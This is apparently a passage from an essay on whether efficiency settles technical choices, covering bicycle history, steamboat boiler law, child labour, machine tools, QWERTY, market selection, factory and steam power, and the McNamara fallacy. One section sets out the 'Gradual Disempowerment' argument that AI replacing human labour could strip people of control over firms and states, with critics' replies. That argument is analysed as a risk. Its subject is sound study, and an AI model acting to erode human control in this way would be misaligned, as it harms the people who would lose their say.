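The fast bicycle of the 1870s had a large front wheel with the pedals fixed to its axle. One turn of the pedals turned the wheel once, so a rider on a 54-inch wheel travelled about 14 feet per turn and a rider on a 30-inch wheel less than 8. Only the length of the rider's legs limited the size of the wheel. He sat almost directly above the axle, so a stone in the road could pitch him over the handlebars.

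Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, used the history of this machine to argue for a new way of studying technology. They borrowed a rule from sociologists of science, who try to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. Applied to machines, the rule means that historians may not explain a design's success by saying it worked better, since people at the time disagreed about what counted as working.

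*The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* describes a three-stage method for studying the history of an artifact. The historian first shows that different groups see different problems, and so different successes, in the same artifact, which is called *interpretive flexibility*. She then looks for *closure*, the process by which people stop disagreeing and come to treat one version as "the bicycle". Finally, she relates this process to the wider society.

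*The Social Construction of Technology*, a set of course notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, describes the early riders of high-wheelers as well-off young men who cycled for sport and cared about speed. Many women wanted something steadier, and people thought it improper for a woman to ride a high-wheeler, so women mostly had to use tricycles. The machine that succeeded for the young men was therefore useless to the women. Feenberg goes further and regards the sportsman's racer and the low-wheeled bicycle as two different technologies that shared many parts.

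In 1879 Harry Lawson brought out a low bicycle whose pedals drove the rear wheel through a chain. It sold badly, but later makers succeeded with the idea. A chain can turn a 30-inch wheel 1.8 times for each turn of the pedals, which carries the rider as far as one turn of a 54-inch wheel driven directly by its pedals. By 1898 people used the word "bicycle" to mean a low machine with a rear chain drive, a diamond-shaped frame and air-filled tyres.

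The air tyre is Pinch and Bijker's best-known example of closure. John Boyd Dunlop, who patented his in 1888, meant it to reduce vibration, which was worse on low-wheeled machines. Many cyclists found it ugly, and some complained that it slid sideways on wet roads. Racing cyclists didn't much mind vibration, but then riders with air tyres began to win. In 1890 R. J. Mecredy won every British championship for safety bicycles on them. Racers adopted the tyre to solve a different problem, the need for speed, and Pinch and Bijker call this *closure by redefining the problem*. They also describe *rhetorical closure*, in which a maker reassures people by announcing that a problem has gone, as when advertisements told the public that a bicycle was now safe.

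"Redefining" is a slightly misleading word for what happened with the tyre. The racers had wanted speed all along, and they learned from race results that the tyre gave them more of it. Once a low bicycle with a chain and air tyres was faster than a high-wheeler as well as steadier and more comfortable, the young men and the women could choose the same machine without agreeing on how much risk of injury speed was worth. This is close to dominance, and it fits Ellul's view better than the fame of the case would suggest. The dominance was not complete, because riders who enjoyed the height and the danger lost something, and so did those who disliked cleaning chains.

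Calling the upright racing bicycle the fastest design depends partly on a 1934 decision about which bicycles could set records. In 1933 the French cyclist Francis Faure, lying back on a recumbent bicycle, broke a record for distance ridden in an hour that had stood since before the First World War. The next year the international cycling federation excluded recumbents from its records.

### How good is the evidence about bicycles?

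Several historians of cycling think Pinch and Bijker's account contains too many mistakes to support anything. At a conference in 1999, Nick Clayton, who edited a magazine about old bicycles, attacked Bijker's version in a paper called "Of Bicycles, Bijker, and Bunkum". In the published proceedings, *Cycle History 10*, Lessing, van der Plas and Ritchie call the paper a "devastatingly detailed" exposure of Bijker's historical inaccuracies. Clayton made the argument again in *Technology and Culture* in 2002, where Pinch and Bijker replied that historians could correct the details and keep the approach.

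This is a fair defence of interpretive flexibility as a concept, but the bicycle was also their evidence that the concept explains how designs succeed, and that claim depends on the historical details. Dunlop, for example, recalled testing his first tyre by rolling two wheels across a yard, and the one with the air tyre went much further. If he remembered correctly, he had reason to think about speed from the beginning, and the story that the tyre began as a cure for vibration and only later became a way to win races looks doubtful.

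Feenberg's use of the case has a similar weakness. He says that the high-wheeler and the safety bicycle shared the market for years and that neither was a stage in the other's development. Herlihy's *Bicycle* (2004) divides the same history into a "High Wheel" era followed by a "Safety" era. The two did overlap, but the safety bicycle, which beat the high-wheeler, used the light wire-spoked wheels, ball bearings and hollow steel frames that makers of high-wheelers had worked out how to build.

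Both versions trace the bicycle as an artifact. Cox (2017), in *Rethinking Bicycle Histories*, warns that chronological accounts of this kind tend to hide how differently the bicycle has fitted into transport in different places. A design that suited English racing clubs in 1890 need not have been the best for carrying rice.

### Bursting boilers

The young men who rode high-wheelers mostly risked only their own safety, whereas passengers on American steamboats depended on owners and engineers who decided how strong a boiler to buy and how hard to run it. Feenberg uses steamboat boilers as his main example of a technical code. Philadelphia consulted experts after several bad explosions in 1816, but Congress did not pass an effective law until 1852. The owners objected to the expense of safer boilers and pointed out that more people travelled by steamboat every year, which they took as a sign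 of public confidence. Politicians found that they could win votes by demanding safety.

Feenberg says that steamboat accidents killed 5,000 people between those dates, which is probably too high if he means explosions. John Burke's "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), the standard history, cites an official count of 233 explosions between 1816 and 1848 that killed about 2,560 people and injured 2,100. Feenberg's figure would be about right for the dead and injured together. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) quotes the historian Louis Hunter's higher estimate of 3,270 deaths for the same years. The paper's own data imply another 770 deaths on the western rivers from 1849 to 1852, which would bring Hunter's total to roughly 4,000.

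Burke presented the story as one in which an unregulated industry failed and the government learned to control it. Langlois and colleagues object that he counted deaths without counting travel. They combined corrected lists of explosions with estimates of how far passengers and crew went. Multiplying their death rates by their distances gives the following totals for the western rivers:

| Years | Deaths from explosions | Billions of person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
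|---|---|---|---|
| 1837–1844 | 777 | 6.0 | 130 |
| 1845–1852 | 1,191 | 12.0 | 99 |
| 1853–1860 | 578 | 20.8 | 28 |

Between the first period and the second, deaths rose by half while the risk per mile travelled fell by about a quarter. A correspondent of Scientific American, writing after 1852, recalled that disasters had been "constantly on the increase" before the law. He was right that deaths had increased, but the risk per mile had fallen. A passenger deciding whether to make one journey should look at the risk per mile, while a legislator may reasonably care more about the total number of deaths.

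The law of 1852 then made a large difference. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and they licensed the engineers. Langlois and colleagues estimate that if the earlier trend had continued, there would have been 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853, but the actual rate was 2.2. By 1860 the projected rate had fallen to 3.7, and the actual rate was 2.2. They detected no effect from an earlier federal law, passed in 1838, which required inspections but didn't say what to inspect. Inspectors under that law lived on the $5 that the boat's owner paid them.

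Much of the improvement in boiler safety before 1852 came from better machinery. A steamboat's water pump originally ran off the main shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning at the dock to save time, so the water level dropped and the exposed iron overheated and weakened. Most explosions therefore happened at or near a dock. The "doctor pump", which came into wide use shortly before the 1852 law, kept filling the boiler while the boat stood still. Owners could keep steam up at each stop with less danger to their passengers. Feenberg admires this kind of design, but the pump weakens the conclusion he draws from the same history, that safer boilers required a political decision.

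The other source of improvement was knowledge. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed some 60 people, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a society for applied science in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Its investigators blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved the common belief that water inside an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. They also showed that pumping water into a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure instead of causing the explosion engineers had feared. These findings were true whatever anyone thought a passenger's life was worth. The findings reached few of the people who ran boilers, since the Institute printed only 500 copies of the report. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued long extracts in an edition of 10,000.

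Somebody still had to decide how much safety to pay for. An owner whose boiler burst would probably lose the boat, so he had reason to spend money on prevention, but in proportion to the value of the boat rather than the lives of the people on it. Lawsuits did little to change this, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. Feenberg is right that the law raised the standard by counting harm that owners had mostly left others to bear, but he makes the two sides sound more united than they were. Owners on the western rivers supported a new inspection system as long as the government paid for it, while those on the east coast tended to oppose the legislation. Not everyone accepted the official idea of a safe boiler, either. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) traces the failure of a patent safety guard that the Treasury introduced under the new law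 and that working engineers fought.

### Child labour as a technical necessity

Feenberg pairs the boilers with an 1844 debate in the British Parliament. Factory owners had installed machines that suited small workers, and they called it inefficient to pay adults for tasks that children did as well or better. Sir James Graham warned that shorter hours for women and children would clash with the depreciation of machinery and be "fatal" to manufacturers facing foreign competition.

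Graham's position rested on a real calculation. If a mill's machinery costs £60 a week whether or not it is running, it costs about 83p an hour over a 72-hour week and £1 an hour over a 60-hour week. Unless people work faster, the machinery cost of each unit of output rises by a fifth. The calculation leaves out the harm the long day did to children's bodies and to family life, which Lord Ashley raised in arguing for shorter hours.

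Graham was the Home Secretary and the bill was his, so Feenberg is not quite right to treat him as the manufacturers' spokesman in a fight over abolishing child labour. The main dispute was over whether women and older children should work twelve hours a day or ten. Parliament chose twelve in 1844 and ten in 1847. The 1844 law even lowered the minimum age for factory work from nine to eight, though it limited the youngest children to half a day. Some mills continued to employ children half-time until after the First World War.

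The longer-term history supports part of Feenberg's argument. Britain's cotton industry kept growing after 1847, so Graham was wrong that the change would be fatal. As Feenberg says, work became more intense, and later machines were designed for workers who had been to school. But the change still had real costs, including for families who had relied on a child's wages. Almost nobody today thinks those costs are a reason to bring children back into the mills. People reached that view after living with the results, much as Dewey would have recommended, and could not have reached it in 1844 by comparing costs per yard of cloth.

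### Who controls the machine tool

People at least disagreed openly about safety and childhood. The historian David Noble argued that managers can settle a contest over power while everyone talks about productivity. His book *Forces of Production* (1984) is about machine tools, which cut metal parts to shape. Skilled machinists guided the tools by hand, and after the Second World War engineers tried two ways of automating the work.

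In *record-playback*, a machinist makes the first part while a tape records the tool's movements, and the machine then repeats them. In *numerical control*, a programmer in an office works out the movements from a drawing and puts them on tape as numbers, so no machinist has to make the first part. General Electric had a record-playback system by the late 1940s and did little with it. The US Air Force paid the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to develop numerical control, and later bought more than a hundred of the machines for its suppliers' factories.

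Noble's explanation is that record-playback left the machinist in control of the pace and the know-how, and managers wanted control of both. He quotes an engineer familiar with both systems who described the difference the same way. He thinks engineers also preferred a method that treated machining as mathematics. According to Noble, companies never seriously tested whether record-playback would have been cheaper for ordinary work, and many shops that bought numerical control found they still needed experienced machinists to stop the machine from ruining the part.

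His critics have a simpler explanation for at least some of this. The Air Force wanted wing panels and other parts with surfaces that curve in several directions at once. A machinist turning handles could hardly make such a part accurately, and without an accurate first part there was nothing to record. Francis Reintjes, who had run the MIT laboratory, later described the engineers in a published history as trying to solve this sort of problem, not to discipline a workforce. A recording also contains the machinist's mistakes, and someone has to make a new recording whenever the design changes, while a programmer can alter a few numbers.

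The critics seem to be right about the wing panels. Record-playback could hardly make them at all, so it was not merely a less efficient method. The argument doesn't apply to shops making small batches of simple brackets, the kind of work most machinists did. Military demand explains why numerical control got so much money, and the Air Force could put performance ahead of price. That doesn't show that the same machines were the best choice for shops with no such customer. Noble also gave the military a large role, so he and his critics differ on this point mainly over what to conclude.

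In the early 1980s Arndt Sorge and colleagues compared British and West German factories that used computer-controlled machine tools. The German factories more often let machinists write or change the programs, while the British ones tended to leave this to a separate planning department. So numerical control did not require managers to take programming away from the shop floor, though many had bought it hoping to do so. Manufacturers also used much the same idea as record-playback for paint-spraying robots, which a skilled painter taught by leading the arm through the job.

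### A keyboard for fast typing

Machinists and managers wanted different things from a machine tool, but nearly everyone who uses a keyboard wants to type quickly and accurately. People have still long disagreed about which keyboard is most efficient, which suggests that disputes about efficiency don't always come from disputes about ends.

QWERTY, the usual keyboard layout, dates from the 1870s, when the inventor Christopher Sholes was trying to stop his typewriter's metal arms from jamming. In 1936 August Dvorak, a professor of education, patented a layout that put the most common letters under the strongest fingers. The economist Paul David, in "Clio and the Economics of QWERTY" (1985), used the failure of Dvorak's keyboard to argue that an accident of history can lock people into an inferior standard. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those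 machines because typists knew the layout. David cited US Navy experiments in which the extra speed of retrained typists repaid the cost of retraining them within about ten days of full-time work.

"The Fable of the Keys" (1990), by Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, re-examined the experiments on Dvorak's keyboard. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on it, and after an average of 83 hours their speed rose from 32 words a minute to 56. A second group of 18, who got extra practice on QWERTY, went from 29 to 37. But the Navy's report calculated the two groups' starting speeds differently, in a way that favoured Dvorak's keyboard. Dvorak owned the patent and was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies. Liebowitz and Margolis trusted a 1956 government study by Earle Strong more. His ten typists needed over 25 days, at four hours a day, just to regain their old speed on the new keyboard.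 When they continued practising alongside a group using QWERTY, the QWERTY group improved more. Dvorak's supporters have accused Strong of bias too. Later laboratory studies and simulations mostly gave Dvorak's layout an advantage of a few per cent.

Retraining is worth it only if the typist keeps typing long enough to recover the time it takes. Suppose it takes *H* hours, and afterwards one hour of typing does the work of 1 + *a* hours on the old keyboard. The typist recovers the lost time after *H*/*a* hours. If retraining takes 100 hours and the new layout is 50 per cent faster, this is 200 hours, or five weeks in a full-time job. If the layout is 5 per cent faster, it is 2,000 hours, which is a year of full-time typing or about four years for a clerk who types two hours a day. The dispute over the Navy's data therefore matters, because nearly every office should have switched if David's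 numbers are right, but few had any reason to if the later ones are.

Better experiments could settle how fast each layout is, but David and his critics also make different comparisons. Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether anyone could now gain by switching, after paying for the retraining. If nobody could, they see no inefficiency. David asks whether typists would have been better off had the industry started with another layout. If Dvorak's layout were 5 per cent faster and took equally long to learn, most existing typists should stay with QWERTY, but a country about to buy its first typewriters should choose Dvorak's. A child learning to type today is somewhere in between, because she has no old habit to lose but will often have to use other people's keyboards. The most efficient keyboard depends on when the comparison begins, even though all these typists want to type fast.

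### Why contested designs are a biased sample

Historians tend to choose cases where people argued, because arguments leave letters and patents and make better reading. The bicycle that Pinch and Bijker studied also had ball bearings, and cyclists who disagreed about almost everything else had no reason to want more friction. A collection of studies about ball bearings would make technical choice look far more automatic than one about wheel sizes. There is no good count of how many parts of an ordinary machine resemble the bearings and how many resemble the wheels, so we can't infer from even a long list of contested designs how often the choice of design depends on people's ends.

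A design also usually stops improving once it has lost. Almost nobody spent money on record-playback for machine tools after about 1950, so it would be unfair to compare what existed then with a modern computer-controlled machine, or to assume that record-playback would have caught up. Occasionally a rough test is possible. In the early 1890s a few makers gave high-wheelers gears and air tyres, but riders went on buying safety bicycles, so the high-wheeler did not lose only because it missed the later improvements.

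Disagreement is weak evidence that the options were equally good. Bélidor and Smeaton disagreed about waterwheels by a factor of about twelve, and Bélidor was wrong. Pinch and Bijker's rule that historians should not explain a machine's success by how well it worked is a sensible precaution against assuming that the winner must have been the better machine. But a historian who follows this rule cannot then claim to have found that how well the machine worked made no difference.

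## Competition: whether markets and evolution supply the end

A firm that still built only high-wheelers in 1900 would have had very few customers, whatever its owner thought a bicycle was for. This suggests another way to defend Ellul. Perhaps nobody has to choose an end, because firms with less profitable methods go bankrupt and animals with less successful habits leave fewer offspring. Given enough time, only the most efficient methods would remain in use, and "efficient" would mean good at keeping firms in business or helping animals reproduce.

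Economists developed this idea to answer critics who said that real managers do not make the calculations in economics textbooks. Milton Friedman replied in 1953 that it hardly matters how managers decide, because firms that happen to act as if they were maximising profit prosper and expand, while the others lose money and shrink. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, trace the history of this argument, which they call the market selection hypothesis, and show that it can fail when its conditions don't hold.

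### A profit is enough

Three years before Friedman, the economist Armen Alchian put forward a more cautious version in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the travellers will be later, although none of them planned anything. Those still moving were only lucky, though we might call them far-sighted. If somebody moved the petrol to another road, different travellers would keep going.

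Alchian says that a firm survives if it makes some profit, which is easier than making the largest possible profit. The fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners are loafing. Competition can select only from the methods that people have tried, so if every bakery in a town wastes flour, the one that wastes least may do well for decades, until somebody opens a better one.

Owners can improve their firms by copying successful ones or by trial and error, but Alchian doubts that either will lead them to the best method. He argues that a firm can keep improving until no small change helps and still miss the best method, because reaching it might require doing worse for a while.

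A firm's long survival does not show that it chose well. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A hundred-year-old company might have survived through the same kind of luck.

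Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson described conditions in which Friedman's argument works. Blume and Easley (2007) explain in *Market Competition and Selection* that in this model prices are fixed, all firms can use the same technology, and each firm grows by reinvesting its earnings. The most profitable firms grow fastest and eventually dominate. But Nelson and Winter pointed out that the most profitable way of making decisions may change with market conditions.

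### Wealth that grows fastest

Alchian also objected that "maximise profit" is not a clear instruction when nobody knows the future. One plan may have a higher average profit than another but also a higher risk of ruin.

Suppose an investor has £100 and can bet repeatedly, at even money, on something that happens 60 per cent of the time. Every pound she stakes returns £1.20 on average, so she maximises her expected wealth by staking everything each time. But one loss would leave her with nothing, and her chance of surviving ten rounds is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

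If she stakes a fraction *f* of her wealth instead, each win multiplies it by 1 + *f* and each loss by 1 − *f*. Over many rounds she wins about 60 per cent of the time, so her wealth grows at an average rate per round of

$$g(f)=0.6\ln(1+f)+0.4\ln(1-f).$$

This is highest when *f* is 0.2, which gives growth of about 2 per cent a round.

| Share staked each round | Average wealth after ten rounds | Wealth after six wins and four losses |
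|---|---|---|
| 10% | £122 | £116 |
| 20% | £148 | £122 |
| 40% | £216 | £98 |
| 100% | £619 | £0 |

Six wins and four losses is the most likely result. The average of £619 in the last row comes entirely from the rare investor who wins ten times in a row and ends with £102,400.

Staking 20 per cent here is an example of the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected growth rate of wealth when somebody bets repeatedly at fixed odds. In 1992 Blume and Easley proved a related result for a market, where the odds depend on what the other investors buy. Each asset in their model pays out in only one possible state of the world, and each investor has a rule for how much to save and how to divide the savings among the assets. If one investor's rule always gives the highest expected growth in her share of the total wealth, she eventually owns all of it. She can achieve this by saving at least as large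 a share of her wealth as anyone else and dividing her savings in proportion to the true probabilities. (The Kelly bettor does the same, since staking £20 of £100 at even money has the same result as putting £60 on one outcome and £40 on the other.)

An example with two investors shows why this works. It rains in 60 per cent of periods. In each period, Ada puts 60 per cent of her wealth on rain and 40 per cent on sun, while Bob puts 80 per cent on rain and 20 per cent on sun. They buy at the same prices, so the prices cancel out of the ratio of Ada's wealth to Bob's. Rain multiplies that ratio by 60/80, or 0.75, and sun multiplies it by 40/20, or 2. After six rainy periods and four sunny ones, the ratio has grown by a factor of 0.75⁶ × 2⁴, or about 2.8.

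Now suppose that Ada spends 15 per cent of her wealth on herself in each period and Bob spends nothing on himself. After the same ten periods, the ratio of Ada's wealth to Bob's has fallen to 0.56 of its starting value. Bob will eventually own nearly everything, even though his forecasts are worse.

Money is useful for most ends, but few people want wealth only so that it can grow. Ada may be content with her choice. Someone who has £100 and must repay £200 tonight should stake it all on a single round, because this gives a 60 per cent chance of paying the debt. Blume and Easley point out that a market can drive out rational investors if irrational investors' wealth grows faster.

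Firms face a similar conflict. A firm that tries to maximise the expected value of its dividends will limit its cash reserves. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that such a firm will almost certainly go bankrupt eventually, because some run of losses will use up the reserves. Firms that keep more money back have a chance of lasting for ever. After a long time, nearly all the surviving firms may therefore be ones that did not maximise expected dividends for their owners.

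The result also depends on which contracts people can make. Blume and Easley report that investors with correct beliefs do win in the long run if people can trade claims on every possible event, everyone is equally patient, and the economy does not grow or shrink without limit. If some of those claims don't exist, optimists can push an asset's price so high that better-informed investors prefer to spend their money now and may then disappear from the market.

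### When success depends on the competition

Bob's rule would have done badly against someone who saved as much as he did but forecast better. In biology, success can depend so heavily on what rivals do that no strategy is best.

Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types. Orange-throated males are aggressive and hold large territories, blue-throated males hold smaller ones and guard their mates, and yellow-throated males look like females and sneak into other males' territories. In 1996 the biologists Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported that each type could beat one of the others. Orange males take mates from blue ones. Yellow males get past orange ones, who have too much ground to watch, but blue males keep yellow ones out. When one type becomes common, the type that beats it has the most offspring, an effect biologists call *frequency-dependent selection*. Over about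 six years the most common type changed from blue to orange to yellow and back to blue.

In *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, Dekel and Scotchmer prove that when players inherit fixed strategies, a strategy can survive without ever being the best response to what the others are doing. It may survive by doing fairly well against everyone.

Competition can also make every competitor less efficient. Trees in a forest grow tall to avoid their neighbours' shade. If they were all a third as tall, they would catch about as much sunlight and need much less wood for their trunks, but a single short tree among tall ones would die from lack of light.

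Firms affect one another in a similar way through prices. Suppose one kind of mill saves labour by burning more coal. If most mills are of this kind, coal becomes expensive and the mills that use more labour start to grow. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, built a model in which prices respond to the mix of firms. In their model, only profit-maximising firms can last if the economy settles. But it may never settle, and inefficient firms can then drive out efficient ones. Koopmans had warned in 1957 that economists who base their belief in profit maximisation on natural selection should model the selection itself.

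### What the factory saved

Even where the most profitable method wins, it may not be the one that gets the most out of labour and materials. In "What Do Bosses Do?" (1974), the economist Stephen Marglin argued that the factory beat cottage industry because it gave owners more control over workers. In cottage industry, merchants took yarn to weavers' homes and came back for the cloth. The weavers decided how many hours to work, and some kept a little of the yarn. Factory owners could insist on long hours and guard the yarn, which could raise profits even if an hour's work produced no more cloth.

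Suppose a weaver makes 50 yards of cloth in a 50-hour week at home and 70 yards in a 70-hour week in a factory. Her output per hour is the same, but if the owner makes a penny on each yard, his weekly profit from her work rises from 50p to 70p. Marglin would not call the factory technologically superior, because it produces more only by using more labour. The weaver has lost 20 hours a week that she had chosen to spend in other ways.

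The historian David Landes replied in "What Do Bosses Really Do?" (1986). Workshops with hand-operated machines had long existed but had seldom driven out cottage industry. An owner had to pay for the building and persuade people to come. According to Landes, factories spread when engineers built powered machines too big and expensive for a cottage. He also defended the division of labour on grounds of cost, since an employer who splits up a job needs to pay a skilled worker only for the skilled parts.

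Landes better explains why factories spread when they did, at least in cotton spinning. But powered machines and closer supervision arrived together, so we can't tell from their success how much of the profit came from each. Landes's argument about skill also concerns wages. Splitting up a job may save no time and still be cheaper if the people who do the simple parts earn less.

### Cheap water and expensive steam

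Smeaton had shown how to get the most work out of falling water, but by the 1830s British cotton manufacturers were turning to steam. Malm (2013), in *The Origins of Fossil Capital*, collects evidence against the usual explanations, that they had run out of good rivers or that steam had become cheaper. In 1838 mills used only 3.4 per cent of the potential power of the Irwell, and 7.2 per cent of the Spodden, the most heavily used of eleven rivers in the textile districts. One historian puts the cost per horsepower in 1840 at £59 for water and £86 for steam.

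Malm thinks manufacturers chose steam because it made workers easier to hire and replace. A waterwheel has to be by a river, often far from any town, so the owner of a water mill might have to build a village and persuade people to move there. In 1824 Parliament repealed the laws against trade unions, and strikes spread. The Ashworth brothers, who ran water mills near Bolton, dismissed the leaders of a strike in 1830 and had great trouble replacing them. One Manchester firm could boast that it hired new people if its workers had not turned up by eight or nine on Monday morning.

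The engineer Robert Thom built a system of reservoirs and channels at Greenock to supply new mills with water power. In 1834 about thirty of his waterfalls still had no tenant, though steam power in Glasgow cost nearly seven times as much. Thom attributed this to Glasgow's population, which was already trained for factory work.

Some critics on the left object that Malm gives too much weight to control. Workers' Liberty (2021) replies that the owners wanted the highest profit and that water power had serious drawbacks, as Marx had noticed. *Intermittency, Location and Energy Transitions*, by a geographer at the University of Toronto Mississauga, accuses Malm of excusing water power for being unreliable, hard to expand and tied to one place, and treats these faults as part of the explanation for steam. Malm answers part of this by showing that waterwheels turned more smoothly than steam engines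 until the mid-1830s, but this does not address the shortage of water in a dry summer.

The two sides agree on more than they seem to, because steam in a town could be more profitable than water in the country even if each horsepower cost more. In 1826 an anonymous spinner calculated that water was cheaper by £1 10s per horsepower, but thought the cost of building a village and gathering workers outweighed this saving. A town mill may therefore have made cotton at a lower total cost, even though water was the cheaper source of power.

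Malm's evidence still raises a problem for anyone who measures efficiency by profit. A mill in a town saved bricks and avoided long stoppages for lack of workers, which saved real resources. Its owner could also replace strikers easily, which kept wages down. Both advantages raised his profit, but lower wages only moved money from the workers to him. The accounts also left out the harm from coal smoke, an externality.

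The case also suggests that competition can exclude a good method that no firm can adopt alone. Malm, in *Fossil Capital*, describes plans for large reservoirs that would have used Britain's rivers more fully. The plans needed rival manufacturers to cooperate, which they would not do, so the mills that survived had never competed against mills supplied by such reservoirs.

### More cloth or shorter days

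The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978) that competition also pushes firms to use better methods to increase output rather than reduce work. If a new machine doubles the number of shirts a factory can make in an hour, the factory could make the same number in half the time or twice as many in the same time. Selling the extra shirts earns money that it can spend on more machines, while halving hours on full pay earns nothing extra and leaves it open to being undercut by a rival that makes more shirts. Cohen concluded that capitalism favours output in this way even in countries so rich that people might be better off with more free time.

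An economist could reply that workers who want shorter hours can accept less pay for them. An employer who offered a four-day week could then hire good people cheaply and would not lose to his rivals. This works to some extent, but an employee can rarely choose her hours freely, and a team or production line may need everyone there at once. Competition also affects what people want, because a family that works less may lose the house it likes to one that works more.

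Working hours have fallen since the 1870s, when a full-time worker often worked about 3,000 hours a year. The average is now about 1,800 in the United States and under 1,400 in Germany, where it is lower partly because more people work part-time. Both countries have competitive firms and similar technology, so competition doesn't determine how people divide productivity gains between goods and free time. Cohen's argument is more convincing as a claim about a bias, which unions, laws and workers' own preferences can counteract.

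### A cause is not an end

Weeds survive in a garden because they grow quickly and are hard to pull up, but that gives the gardener no reason to want them. Similarly, a method's profitability can explain why it is in use and still leave open whether people are better off for using it. Selection explains what survives, but it supplies an end only if somebody decides that survival or growth is what matters.

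Ellul could accept this and say it makes no difference. If firms that refuse the most profitable method disappear, their owners' other ends will disappear from business too. He may be right about a single firm with many close rivals. A mill owner who thought children belonged in school could not easily pay adults to do their work while his competitors employed children.

Parliament could change which mills survived by limiting children's working hours in every mill at once. Similarly, once American inspectors tested every steamboat's boilers, an owner could no longer beat his rivals by buying a weak one. Alchian explains how this works even if managers never respond. If wages go up, firms that use more machinery and less labour have lower costs than their rivals, so they are more likely to survive. A government that raises the minimum wage or taxes coal therefore changes which firms those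 are.

Prices and laws determine much of what competition selects for, and people chose many of those laws, often for reasons unrelated to profit. Still, governments can't make every method succeed. No law can make an undershot wheel do more work than the water that drives it, and a country that makes its factories much more expensive to run may lose business abroad, as Sir James Graham feared.

### When firms no longer need people

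Governments also compete with one another. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that, with artificial intelligence, people could lose control of their societies even if no machine rebels, because institutions that keep people in charge would lose to those that don't.

Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, but even more because these institutions depend on human work. About 60 per cent of United States income pays for labour. If AI systems do that work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human managers will fall behind and investors will move their money elsewhere. People will then have less to spend and can no longer threaten to strike. A state that gets most of its taxes from AI companies will have less reason to listen to its citizens,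 and the companies can use their wealth to influence the law. The economy might grow quickly throughout while producing less and less of what people want.

David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, applies the same reasoning to the past in an interview with Robert Wiblin, saying that democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and shared power with them had stronger armies and economies. If so, the selection that favoured democracy could work against it once states no longer need educated citizens.

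Laws already affect this competition. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers pay social security contributions for human workers and must follow rules on their wages and safety, while using AI systems brings few similar costs. Suppose a clerk costs £30,000 in wages and £6,000 in employment taxes, and a system that does the same job costs £33,000. The firm saves money by replacing the clerk, but only because of the tax. If the government taxed both equally, or neither, the clerk would be cheaper. But if the system's price fell below the clerk's wage, a government that wanted to keep clerks would have to favour them openly.

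Critics question how strong the pressure would be. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why the few dozen people who control the leading countries and AI companies would compete so hard that they lost power themselves, especially if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. This is a good objection to the claim that *everyone* would lose control, because selection is weakest when there are few competitors and they can make agreements. But the rest of the population might still lose their influence to those few dozen people.

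Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People would notice what was happening, argue about what it meant and organise against it, perhaps before the technology arrived. Jedlička therefore expects conflict and sudden changes of direction instead of a smooth decline.

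Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and reply that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. The history of the cotton mills gives some support to each side. The Ashworths' spinners could hurt their employers because they were hard to replace, while workers in Manchester had less power because others were waiting for their jobs. Such resistance would be much weaker if a machine could replace anyone. Yet Parliament limited women and older children to ten hours a day in 1847, when most factory workers had no vote. The workers had allies among landowners whose income did not depend on the mills, though the mills still needed the workers.

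## Observed organisations: management by what can be counted

A wasteful cotton mill in 1847 risked losing its customers to a competitor. A public hospital can keep patients waiting for a year without going bankrupt, and an army can fight badly for a long time before it loses, so somebody has to decide how to judge them. The people in charge can't see most of what happens in these organisations, so they rely heavily on figures. An organisation can become very good at producing figures, and so more rational in Weber's formal sense, before anyone has decided what the figures are for.

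### How a measure takes the place of an end

Suppose the household buys a meter that shows how much electricity it has used each week, and its members start trying to beat last week's figure. They stop using the dryer and then the oven, so they hang up their laundry and eat sandwiches for dinner. They can truthfully say that they always pick the method that uses the least electricity. But they never decided that electricity mattered more than a hot dinner, and they put it first only because it was what the meter measured.

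This looks very like Ellul's automatism. With only one figure to consider, choosing a method is as easy as comparing 4 with 3, but it is easy because the household has stopped asking what it wants.

Two other faults can look much the same from outside. The household may know that it wants dry clothes but rely on a poor proxy, such as a dryer sensor that misses damp towels. Or it may have a reasonable proxy that somebody games. If the parents pay their son for every dry item he takes off the rack, he may start washing clean socks. In both cases the household has an end and can use it to see that something has gone wrong. Poor proxies and gaming make the most efficient method harder to find, but there may still be one, whereas there is none if nobody has chosen an end.

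The American pollster Daniel Yankelovich described how organisations get into this state. In a 1971 speech to marketing executives he named the *McNamara fallacy* after Robert McNamara, who had run the Ford Motor Company before becoming US Secretary of Defense. Stavrow, in *The McNamara Fallacy*, quotes the usual version, from Yankelovich's *Corporate Priorities* (1972), which has four steps:

1. People measure whatever they can measure easily. Yankelovich thinks this is fine as far as it goes.
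2. They disregard what they can't easily measure, or give it an arbitrary number, which he calls "artificial and misleading".
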